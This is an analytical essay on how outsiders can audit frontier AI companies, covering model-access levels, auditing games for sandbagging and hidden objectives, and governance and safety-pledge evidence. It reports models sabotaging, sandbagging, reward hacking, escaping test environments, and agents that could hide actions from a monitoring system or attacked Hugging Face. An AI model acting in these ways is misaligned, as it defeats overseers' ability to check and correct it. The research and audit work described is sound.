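Leaks weaken this answer, and how much depends on what gets out. If news of a company's progress leaks, the company is back in the public-information case, which is sometimes better and sometimes worse than the private one. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat successful espionage this way. If code or weights leak, the company's lead shrinks, which is the danger Bostrom described. A shared supervisor is an especially attractive target because it holds several companies' secrets. Its staff may also later work for a rival, and Bostrom noted that job changes are an important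 way ideas spread between laboratories.

Theft by a single rival could be worse than anything in these models, where all competitors are equally well informed. A leader that doesn't know about the theft might pause for six months of safety work because it wrongly believes it is still ahead.

Still, the risk of leaks through outside reviewers should be compared with what would leak without them. A company's employees, contractors and suppliers already know its secrets, and intelligence agencies are trying to steal them. Admitting a dozen reviewers adds to the risk, but a reviewer who reads the company's risk analysis and launch plans adds much less than one who can copy the weights. The possibility of leaks is therefore a strong reason to limit what reviewers can take away, but only a weak reason to show them nothing.

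### The four options in the AI 2040 plan

The AI 2040 plan proposes an agreement between the United States and China to regulate and slow AI development, which goes much further than admitting a few reviewers. The agreement is meant to let each government verify the other's compliance without trusting it. The plan discusses four ways of running the data centres where companies develop new models.

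| Option | What leaves the development site | New training | Authors' rough estimate of the share of algorithmic progress that gets out | How well outsiders can debate a safety case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all algorithms, code and experiments, open to the public, but not the weights | Yes | 67% | Very well |
| Filtered transparency | Reports with sensitive parts removed, weights bound for the data centres that serve customers, and researchers going home | Yes | 47% | Depends on what is removed |
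| Algorithmic security | Weights bound for the data centres that serve customers, while researchers and auditors stay on site and send nothing out | Yes | 14% | Hardly at all |
| Shutdown | Declarations of computing power and the results of physical inspections | No | No new algorithms to leak | No new safety cases to debate |

The estimate for the first option is below 100% because some progress is in large data sets, which would not all become public. The authors concede that they are not security experts, and they would like experts to make their own forecasts.

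They prefer total research transparency, chiefly because they fear bad regulation more than secret projects. Officials would have to decide which capabilities and methods are too dangerous, and if the evidence were secret, the only well-informed people they could consult would be employees of the companies they regulate. If the evidence were public, anyone could find flaws in a safety case. The authors also argue that secrecy helps people who want to abuse power. Under total transparency, a company or government that trained a hidden loyalty into a model would leave a record that others could follow.

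They also expect openness to weaken the race, which is nearly the opposite of Bostrom's view. Once every discovery is public, a company gains little by making one first. Their example is models that reason in a form people cannot read. Many researchers think such models would be bad for safety, but each company has a reason to work on them in case the others do. That reason would largely disappear if every company could see that no other was trying and knew it would share in any results.

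Whether Bostrom's objection applies to the AI 2040 plan depends on whether the agreement between the two governments holds. He opposed sharing algorithms because a leader with close rivals cannot pause without risking its lead. Under the plan, the two governments limit everyone's speed, so a company can have close rivals and still go slowly. If the agreement collapsed after a few years of total transparency, many companies and at least two governments would have nearly the same algorithms and no limit on how fast they could use them.

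The authors acknowledge other drawbacks. Secret projects would get hold of algorithms more easily. The authors' main remedy is to limit the development of new algorithms, which again depends on the agreement. Companies might avoid research that makes them look bad, such as tests for misbehaviour, if they could not keep the results private. The authors also expect the leading companies and much of the US executive branch to dislike the proposal. A separate safeguard for the weights would cap data leaving for the public database at about one megabyte per second, but a terabyte could still get out in about twelve days.

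Filtered transparency is the closest of the four to partial openness. The authors object that it relies on a small group inside the boundary to notice every mistaken assumption, which is a real weakness. But they estimate that it would keep about half of algorithmic progress from getting out, compared with a third under total transparency. It is also the only one of the four that a single company could begin to imitate now without publishing its algorithms, confining its staff or stopping its research.

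## What can outsiders learn from each level of access to a model?

Limiting what a reviewer can take away makes it safer to admit them, but they are likely to find out less. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), the best-known case for deeper access, distinguishes four main kinds. With black-box access, an evaluator can send a model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some information about what happens inside the model. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect all of the internals and train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers material about the model, such as training data, code and the developer's own test results. As far as the public knew in 2024, outside audits of the leading closed models had relied almost entirely on black-box access.

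### Queries to the public product

An evaluator with the same access as any customer can find out what customers can make the product do. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, noting that it shows how the system behaves in practice and that the same method works whatever the model's design. Testing the public product also reveals almost nothing that a rival couldn't learn by buying access, although a careless evaluator might publicise a way around the safeguards before the developer has fixed it.

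Querying a model can reveal failures, but no finite number of queries can rule them out. The results depend on which inputs the evaluator thinks of. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. If the product won't help with a dangerous request, a customer can't tell whether the model lacks the ability, was trained to refuse, or had its answer blocked by a filter. If an evaluator finds something dangerous in a released product, the public already has access to it.

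### Queries with the safeguards removed

Developers can let evaluators query a model before release and with fewer safeguards. Some provide a helpful-only model, which answers even harmful requests. Evaluators can then test how the model could help a criminal who got past the safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how experts tried their own biological scenarios on helpful-only models and scored how much the answers would help a novice. Testers in cybersecurity and biosafety also tried models with and without safeguards, which shows how much difference the safeguards make.

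A low score is still ambiguous. The model may lack the ability, or the evaluator may not have found the prompt that brings it out. The model may also be sandbagging, which means performing below its real ability on a test.

A careless evaluator may leak the model's answers, some of which could be instructions for causing harm. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that a malicious evaluator could use an unrestricted model to help with a cyberattack. Models can also get out of the test environment. OpenAI has reported incidents in outside cyber evaluations where a misconfigured environment let models reach the public internet.

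### The chain of thought

A model's written reasoning can show why it gave an answer that looks innocent. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained models to sabotage Anthropic and then audited them. In one transcript, an employee pressed a model to release another AI system without authorisation, and it refused. But its reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotage and the possibility that, if this was a test, refusing would earn it more freedom to do damage later.

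OpenAI has given several outside organisations direct access to chains of thought to look for sandbagging and scheming. This evidence is incomplete, because a model may be able to act on a habit learned in training without writing anything down. Casper and colleagues also note that models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how the models reached them. Sharing chains of thought also carries a risk, since a large collection of leaked transcripts would give rivals material for distillation.

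### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, often on a small set of examples. An evaluator can use it to test what a model could do if someone else retrained it. This test matters most when the weights are public or customers can fine-tune the model, since researchers have almost entirely undone a model's safety training with a few harmful examples.

Fine-tuning can also reveal a model's hidden abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a contest between two teams, most of whose members worked at the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, training two to underperform on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other team had to identify those two. After 160 hours with transcripts, prompts and readings of the models' internals, the second team had classified only one model correctly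 and had wrongly flagged all three of the normal ones. With another 80 hours and permission to fine-tune, it identified the underperforming model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full ability of both underperforming models. It sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, even without proof of it. They caution that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that underperform for other reasons. An evaluator also needs a correct answer to train on, which may not exist for an open-ended task.

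An evaluator who makes a model more dangerous also creates a method that could leak. Fine-tuning at full scale takes equipment and expertise that few outsiders have. OpenAI did the training itself to test how dangerous malicious users could make its open-weight gpt-oss models. Over several weeks, it shared the methods and results with outside reviewers, and it changed the final procedure in response to their comments.

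### Weights and internal activations

Before a language model picks its next word, it gives every possible word a probability. An evaluator who can see these probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular harmful sentence without waiting for it to appear. If the chance is one in 10,000, an evaluator who can only read outputs will need 10,000 attempts, on average, to see the sentence once.

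Activations are the numbers that a model's nodes produce as it processes a text. Casper and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who wants to know whether a model tailors its answers to each user's politics. With queries alone, the evaluator can only collect cases in which the model doesn't seem to do this. But if a classifier cannot tell from the activations whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal, the evaluator has much better reason to think the model isn't responding to the user's stated politics.

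White-box access also includes gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output. Gradients make it much easier to find inputs that defeat a model's safeguards. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by working them out on open models, where they could compute gradients, and then trying them on the closed ones.

Activations are still hard to interpret. In the sandbagging contest, simple classifiers run on activations identified one of the underperforming models, but also falsely flagged models that weren't sandbagging and just had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

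An evaluator can study a model's weights without having a copy that could leak. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators run any analysis they choose through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Evaluators could also work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The interface needs careful design because someone could reconstruct the weights from certain combinations of weights and activations.

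### Checkpoints, training data and training records

An evaluator needs the model's history to trace where a behaviour came from. Casper and colleagues cite audits of widely used data sets that uncovered hateful and child-abuse material that earlier users had overlooked. Training records can also help an evaluator decide where to look. For instance, if the people who rated a model's answers were unrepresentative, an evaluator can guess which biases the model might have picked up.

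One claim under review in Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI has agreed to provide checkpoints, data and records of its interventions in training. These can show what OpenAI rewarded, but not what the models learned from it.

Rivals could copy leaked methods for selecting and filtering data, and attackers could study leaked safety-training prompts for weaknesses.

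### The January 2026 taxonomy

Charnock and colleagues built on the 2024 categories in a taxonomy of access for tests of dangerous capabilities. It has three dimensions: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it and how long they have. More of one cannot fully make up for less of another. For example, a backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, can be very hard to find with queries alone, even for an evaluator who has the whole training set. An evaluator with only a few days won't have time to use a lot of documentation.

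Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice are expected to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't define "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels that they believe match three standards in the Code.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Working days | Standard in the Code, as the authors read it |
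|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries, including to checkpoints and helpful-only versions; chain of thought; safety filters on or off | Topics in the training data, model specification, brief statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 | Best practice |
| 2 | Also fine-tuning, word probabilities and control over how the model picks words | Also the methods of internal tests and the settings of the deployed system | At least 20 | State of the art |
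| 3 | Also activations, gradients and full access to the safety filters | Also a detailed breakdown of training data, full internal test reports and rules on employees' access | More than 20 | More innovative |

They suggest the first level of access for minor updates and low-risk models, the second for significant jumps in capability, and the third for step changes or for launches that depend on the evaluators' results. The first level includes access to checkpoints because the evaluator only queries them. The second level adds no information about training data because no leading company appeared to have disclosed more than the first level includes.

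Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, far short of the 20 working days considered "best practice". As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tested a closed model with white-box access, the third level. OpenAI's November arrangement with Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals, may change that.

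Charnock and colleagues are fairly optimistic about the trade-off between rigour and security. Deeper access helps evaluators catch dangers they would otherwise miss, and it can also correct exaggerated fears, because evaluators can repeat tests and see more of the context. But even word probabilities can reveal a closed model's size and architecture, gradients may help someone recover its weights, and supervising visitors takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements, and they consider the second level clearly within reach. They don't estimate how often such measures fail, which a company would want to know before relying on them at the third level.

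### Experiments with hidden objectives

Researchers test whether audits work by planting a flaw in a model and asking people who don't know what the flaw is to find it. Anthropic researchers did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the objective of reward hacking, or getting high scores by exploiting flaws in how it is graded, and trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the objective.

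One technique from the experiment had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model had learned to conceal its secret in the assistant's replies, but it might be more likely to reveal it when writing as the user.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025 Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced AI agents that could play it repeatedly. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it stuck with an early guess. When researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to winning. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the rates may be too high.

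Another agent wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers specified, and 88% of its runs produced a test that distinguished models with the behaviour from those without it. A separate agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of targets. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret preference for Russia's interests, and varied the training to produce 56 models. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text.

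Tools that read or altered activations did less well. They raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on one group of easier models, but lowered it by about four percentage points on the hardest group. This seems to weaken the case for white-box access, but it doesn't justify limiting evaluators to the public product, because the most successful tools needed control over the raw format of a query, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer. Deeper access also helps little if an evaluator lacks the skill or time to use it. The agents used their tools poorly, and in two thirds of the runs where a simpler text-completion tool was available, they never used it.

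Human judgment made a large difference in the sabotage study. Treutlein and colleagues gave an auditor three sabotaging models and two harmless ones, along with reports and about 2,100 transcripts from an automated agent. The auditor classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's summaries and scores exposed only one of the sabotaging models. The agent had flagged damning passages from the other two, but lost them when it combined thousands of results. An evaluator who receives only a summary of a company's automated tests could miss such passages. The study was an easy case, since nobody had trained the sabotaging models to hide what they were doing.

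### Planted and naturally arising objectives

When researchers plant an objective in a model, they know what a method should find, so they can show that it can find that kind of flaw. This is much weaker evidence of how often the method would find an objective that arose by accident. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, while a natural flaw could be spread more widely. They may also be harder to find, because researchers can deliberately train the model to fool evaluators. In *AuditBench*, average success across the tools ranged from 51% to 22% depending on how the researchers had trained the models, and nobody knows which kind of training best represents future commercial models.

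Auditors in these games also know that someone has planted something, or at least that some of the models may be bad. A real evaluator doesn't know whether there is anything to find, so can't tell when to stop looking. Real models may also recognise a test and behave better during it, which these saboteurs weren't trained to do.

### What model access leaves out

An evaluator with the weights, every checkpoint and all the training data could not tell how many copies of a model the company is running internally, what those copies have permission to change or whether anyone reads the alerts they trigger. The third access level includes the company's rules on which employees may use the model, but rules are weak evidence of what employees do.

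In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. Studying the models' weights would not have revealed this flaw, because it was in the monitoring system.

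METR said in October that outsiders who experiment on unreleased models should ideally have much the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). With that access, an evaluator could see how a company runs its models now, but would still have to ask its leaders what they plan to do with the next one.

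## What can outsiders learn about a company's goals and plans?

Nobody can observe a goal directly, so a company's leaders can describe their plans honestly and still leave an inspector unsure what they want. Suppose one company builds the most capable models it can for profit, and another does so because it believes only a leading company can influence the others. Both will raise money, buy chips and promise to benefit humanity. They will act differently only when safety and profit conflict, so an inspector learns most from cases where keeping a promise would reduce profit.

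Plans are easier to check than goals because they come with dates and amounts, although a company can change them. Outsiders can learn about both from six kinds of evidence: governance documents, safety frameworks, model specifications, the division of computing power and staff, records of decisions, and employees' testimony.

### Founding and governance documents

A company's charter, bylaws and share structure determine what its directors may lawfully pursue and who can dismiss them. Companies lose little by disclosing these documents, which contain no technical secrets, and anyone can check much of their content in public filings. The documents can still mislead outsiders, because they don't show how directors apply their legal duties in closed meetings.

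Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in October before selling shares to the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), the prospectus uses the term "Company Purpose", meaning the development of advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, 42 times. Anthropic also warns investors that it may not achieve this purpose. Prospectuses usually contain both lofty aims and such warnings, so neither is strong evidence of what Anthropic wants.

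The voting rules are better evidence. The blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders will largely run the company through a special class of share. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to keep it to its purpose. Public shareholders will have no say. This protects the purpose from investors who want higher profits, but not from the founders if they change their minds.

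### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with both shareholders and a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity".

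OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General's Office (2025) contains much the same terms as Delaware's:

- The nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can demand precautions or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
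- The committee's chair may observe the corporation's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.

The officials gained much less power to check whether the directors obey. In California, senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter, and some of the nonprofit's directors must be available twice a year. OpenAI must supply timely information about its operations and its progress towards the mission. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to certain changes, such as a new mission or a change of control. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review those changes.

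The memorandum does not entitle the officials to read the committee's minutes, test a model or choose which employees to interview. In its last paragraph, the attorney general states that he is relying "expressly and solely" on what OpenAI has told him. He kept his ordinary legal powers, including subpoenas. But California alleged in a November 2026 lawsuit that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has ruled on the allegation, and OpenAI says it has cooperated.

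Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, has tried to check the agreements from outside. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the original proposal. In September 2026, the coalition reviewed 20 commitments individually (Not For Private Gain, 2026). It rated only five "compliant" and another eight "presumed compliant". The second rating generally meant that the coalition saw no sign of a breach but could not confirm that OpenAI had kept the commitment.

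Four of the five confirmed commitments concern things like the location of the headquarters and the publication of OpenAI's charter. The fifth is the committee's power to delay releases. Outsiders know the committee has used this power because its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, or explained what it counts as a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions need the committee's approval.

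Not For Private Gain rated three commitments "potentially noncompliant", including the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions. It argues that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided its agents' attack on Hugging Face. That is good evidence of carelessness but weak evidence that anyone put profit first, because directors can make bad decisions even when they think only of the mission. Those who do weigh profit can describe it as part of the mission, by arguing that OpenAI must stay ahead to do good. To find out whether the directors weighed profit, someone would have to read the papers they saw and learn which alternatives they rejected.

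The coalition also complained that OpenAI had not yet named a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign page, reports that the appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, met the requirement for a second such director on September 9, about six weeks before the deadline. The other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors sit on both boards. Outsiders can check how many directors are independent, but not how often those two prevail when the board disagrees.

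The charter that OpenAI must publish makes an unusually specific promise: if another careful project with compatible values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. Bostrom recommended pledges of collaboration between developers, and this is one of the few that an inspector could examine in detail. The inspector could ask who would decide that a rival qualified, and whether anyone has worked out how OpenAI would hand over its staff and computing power. If nobody has, the promise is at best a sincere intention without a plan for carrying it out.

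### Safety frameworks and roadmaps

A company's safety framework is evidence of which dangers the company takes seriously. Outsiders can compare the promises in it with the company's visible actions, and each version with the one before. Publishing a framework reveals few technical secrets. The main drawback for the company is that a clear promise limits its freedom, which gives it a reason to write vaguely.

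In its Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, OpenAI promises to stop further development when a model reaches a critical level of certain dangerous capabilities. In May 2026 it published a second framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls the second framework a watered-down version of the first. The second leaves out the promise to stop, makes consulting outsiders optional and mostly covers models released to the public, whereas the first also covers internal deployment.

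OpenAI could face penalties in California if it breaches the newer, weaker framework. The difference between what a company promises voluntarily and what it promises under threat of a penalty is a clue to how committed it is to the promises it makes only voluntarily. However, lawyers tend to draft any binding document narrowly, even when the client intends to do more.

Outsiders can sometimes catch a company missing its own deadlines. OpenAI had said it would update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached a critical level, but it rated its Astra model critical for cyber capabilities before making the update. It did pause some training and testing as Astra approached the threshold, and in August it promised a revision. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that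 OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. Outsiders can easily notice that a document is missing, but they can't tell whether the company did the assessment and kept it private or never did it.

Outsiders can compare versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to see how the company's commitments have changed. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped a pledge to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies more on risk reports and roadmaps of planned safety work.

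Anthropic published both versions of the policy, so anyone could see this change. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) called it a "walk-back" and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. It credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework that includes commitments to outside audits.

Outsiders cannot learn from the two texts how close Anthropic had come to a pause, how it would measure a significant lead or what its own safety staff thought. The texts are also a poor guide to why it changed the pledge. Its leaders may have concluded, much as Bostrom feared, that a company with close rivals achieves little by stopping alone, or they may have seen that the pledge was about to become expensive. Forecasts, drafts and emails from the months before the change could help an inspector judge which explanation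 is right. The plan is clearer than the motive, since Mowshowitz also reads the October prospectus as ruling out slowing down alone.

### Announced plans for automated research

OpenAI has published one of its most important plans. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it gave March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. It also said that, by its own measurements, it had reached an earlier milestone, an automated "research intern" that does well-defined tasks under human direction.

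The date gave governments and the public 18 months' notice of something that could greatly speed up AI development. But announcing a target also promotes the company to investors and recruits, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the target. An inspector could find out how seriously the company takes the date by asking how much computing power it has reserved for the project and which internal milestones it has set. More importantly, the inspector could ask what evidence of safety OpenAI would require before letting such a system run, and who could call it off.

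Anthropic has a similar plan. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as making "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, the core of its business, and as warning that it will lose to rivals if it fails. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits, so a plan disclosed there deserves more weight than one in a blog post. Publishing a target date may encourage rivals to hurry. But when the leading companies have already announced the same aim, each gives away little by adding details about its safeguards.

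### Model specifications and undisclosed loyalties

A model specification is evidence of a company's intent only if the company trains towards it. The published version could differ from the one that staff use, or training could reward something else by accident. Anyone can compare a released model's behaviour with the published version, but they can't tell from a mismatch whether the company tried to make the model follow it and failed, or never tried.

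An inspector with access to training records could do better by following these steps:

1. Obtain the instructions that the company gives to the people and AI systems that score the model's answers, and compare them with the published specification clause by clause.
2. Choose clauses that could cost the company money or embarrassment, such as honesty about its products' faults.
3. Draw a random sample of training examples to which those clauses apply, and check which answers earned the higher reward.
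4. Test checkpoints from before and after that stage of training to see whether behaviour moved in the promised direction.

If the scorers consistently rewarded flattering answers about the company's products, the inspector would have found a conflict between the model's training and its specification, whether or not anyone intended it. Emails or meeting notes might show whether managers knew. Scoring instructions are valuable to rivals, so a company would probably want the inspector to read them on its premises and publish only the conclusions.

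The hardest case is an undisclosed loyalty, where someone trains a model to favour a particular person, such as the chief executive, and to hide it. The simplest test is to send the model many pairs of requests that differ only in a name. If the model helps investigate misconduct by a stranger but makes excuses for the chief executive, that difference needs an explanation. But this test will miss a loyalty that appears only after a secret phrase or login, or only in a version reserved for the company's leaders.

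Searching the training data may help, but random sampling is a poor way to do it. If someone hides 250 examples that teach a model loyalty to one person among a million harmless ones, an inspector who reads 3,000 at random has a 47% chance of seeing none of them. Searching for the names of executives would be faster, unless the examples identify the person indirectly.

The inspector should therefore also account for the whole training process by listing every training run between the first checkpoint and the finished model, with the data it used and the people who approved it. The inspector can then compute a digital fingerprint of the audited weights and check that it matches the copies in use, including internal ones. A gap in the records would deserve an explanation even if the model passed every behavioural test. The inspector should also check whether one employee could add training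 data without a colleague's approval.

None of this could prove that a model has no hidden loyalty. In the *AuditBench* experiments, automated investigators missed many planted behaviours even with good tools. An inspector could more plausibly show that planting a loyalty would have taken several people and left traces.

### Computing power and staff

Chips and skilled researchers are scarce, so how a company divides them is often better evidence of its priorities than its statements. This evidence is among the hardest to obtain, because a breakdown of computing power would reveal to rivals what the company is working on.

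In July 2023, OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. In May 2024 the team's two leaders left and OpenAI dissolved it. *Fortune* reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its computing budget had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Jan Leike, one of the leaders, wrote publicly that the team had at times struggled to get computing power.

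The pledge would have been hard to check even with OpenAI's help, because it didn't specify whether the team would get its full share from the first year or mostly near the end. It was also smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power when it made the pledge and doubled its supply every year, 20 units would be only 2.5% of the total after three years. A company can also raise its safety share by relabelling work it would have done anyway, since some alignment research makes products better.

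A better pledge would name a share of current computing power, define what counts as safety research and set a date for each allocation. Systems that schedule jobs on chips normally keep logs, so an inspector could use them to calculate the share and publish only the percentage. Rivals would not learn how much computing power the company has or what any team uses it for.

Investors can already see some of the companies' total computing commitments. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's at roughly $800 billion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a reprint from the *Wall Street Journal*, gives about $750 billion for OpenAI by the end of the decade. From these totals, an outsider can tell how much revenue each company will need, and therefore how costly a long pause would be, but not what share goes to safety.

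Outsiders can learn just as much from staff numbers. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit employed anyone to help oversee the corporation, though the nonprofit had hired people to make grants. The members of the Safety and Security Committee are part-time directors. They could borrow the corporation's employees, but would then depend on the people they are supposed to oversee. OpenAI could easily answer the criticism by publishing the size of the committee's staff and budget.

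Changes in the organisation chart are weaker evidence. *OpenAI Report Card* lists four safety-focused teams that OpenAI dissolved, including superalignment. Its summary dates all four dissolutions to after the October 2025 restructuring, but the superalignment team ended well before that. A dissolved team's members may also continue the same work elsewhere in the company. To find out, an inspector would have to follow the people and their projects rather than the teams' names.

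Contracts can reveal financial interests that don't appear in a budget. According to the same page, documents from Musk's lawsuit showed that Altman and two other OpenAI leaders personally owned shares in the chip company Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract. An inspector who saw only the amount spent on chips would not know to ask about these holdings, though they don't prove that the contract was bad for OpenAI.

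### Records of decisions and exceptions

Minutes, risk assessments and launch approvals can show what leaders knew when they made a choice. The most useful records cover requests for exceptions, such as skipping a test or launching despite an objection. A company that grants exceptions for one launch in 50 treats its rules differently from one that grants them for 40 in 50, even if the rules are identical.

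OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack shows how much more outsiders can learn from such records. Not For Private Gain uses it to describe a series of decisions. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity by the agents to a cyber evaluation, but advised that it wasn't necessary to stop it. On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. Its tools for monitoring the models' chain of thought were not running on the evaluations involved.

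These dates show how the company treated warning signs when stopping would have delayed its work, which no framework could show. They don't show whether the staff involved knew how serious the signs were, or whether any director heard about them. A company that writes its own account after an incident also chooses what to include. An inspector should therefore see the original messages and choose which decisions to review from a complete list, including launches where nothing went wrong.

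Kolter's testimony shows why the complete list matters. He said that the Safety and Security Committee had formally asked for a model to be delayed twice, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted. This is evidence that the committee can slow a launch. But two formal requests could mean the committee is strict if it reviewed five models, or lenient if it reviewed 50. The lack of resistance could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the delays were too short to matter.

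Disclosing decision records can create two problems. The records may contain launch dates, unrepaired security flaws and legal advice, and they can help people who want to sue. Staff who expect outsiders to read their notes may also stop writing down their doubts, which would leave both the company and the inspector worse informed. The company could reduce the first problem by letting inspectors read only the records of safety decisions, and only on its premises. It could reduce the second by requiring a written reason for every exception.

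### Testimony from employees

Employees know things that nobody wrote down, such as whether managers welcome bad news and which rules people ignore. They can also direct an inspector to the right documents. If former OpenAI employees had not spoken about the computing pledge, the public might never have known that anything was wrong.

But each employee sees only part of a company, and most have interests of their own. Current staff may own shares or fear for their jobs, and former staff may be angry. Executives can be frank about some things and vague about others. Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, testified in the Musk case that the corporation "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. Not For Private Gain takes this as a sign that the company's leaders don't see the nonprofit as an overseer. But Taylor was answering a question about research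 staff, so it would be unfair to treat his words as a full account of the nonprofit's duties.

An inspector can reduce these problems by choosing whom to interview, speaking to them without their managers and comparing their accounts with documents. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes discussions with employees among its protocols, though the current pilots limit them. Conversations about how decisions get made don't have to reveal any algorithms. The greater risk to a company is embarrassment, which is a poor reason to forbid them.

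Legal threats can make this evidence misleading by silencing some witnesses. The Future of Life Institute found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company. An inspector who hears few complaints should therefore first ask what agreements employees have signed.

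### Grading companies from public evidence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on evidence of all these kinds, but without inside access. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Staff collected public documents, research papers and test results up to June 3, 2026. They also sent each company a questionnaire, which five companies answered. It had 16 questions about whistleblowing and only three about internal deployment.

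Seven experts then graded each company in each area from A to F. They used absolute standards rather than ranking the companies, decided how much weight to give each indicator, and explained their grades in writing. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 4 for an A to 0 for an F. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

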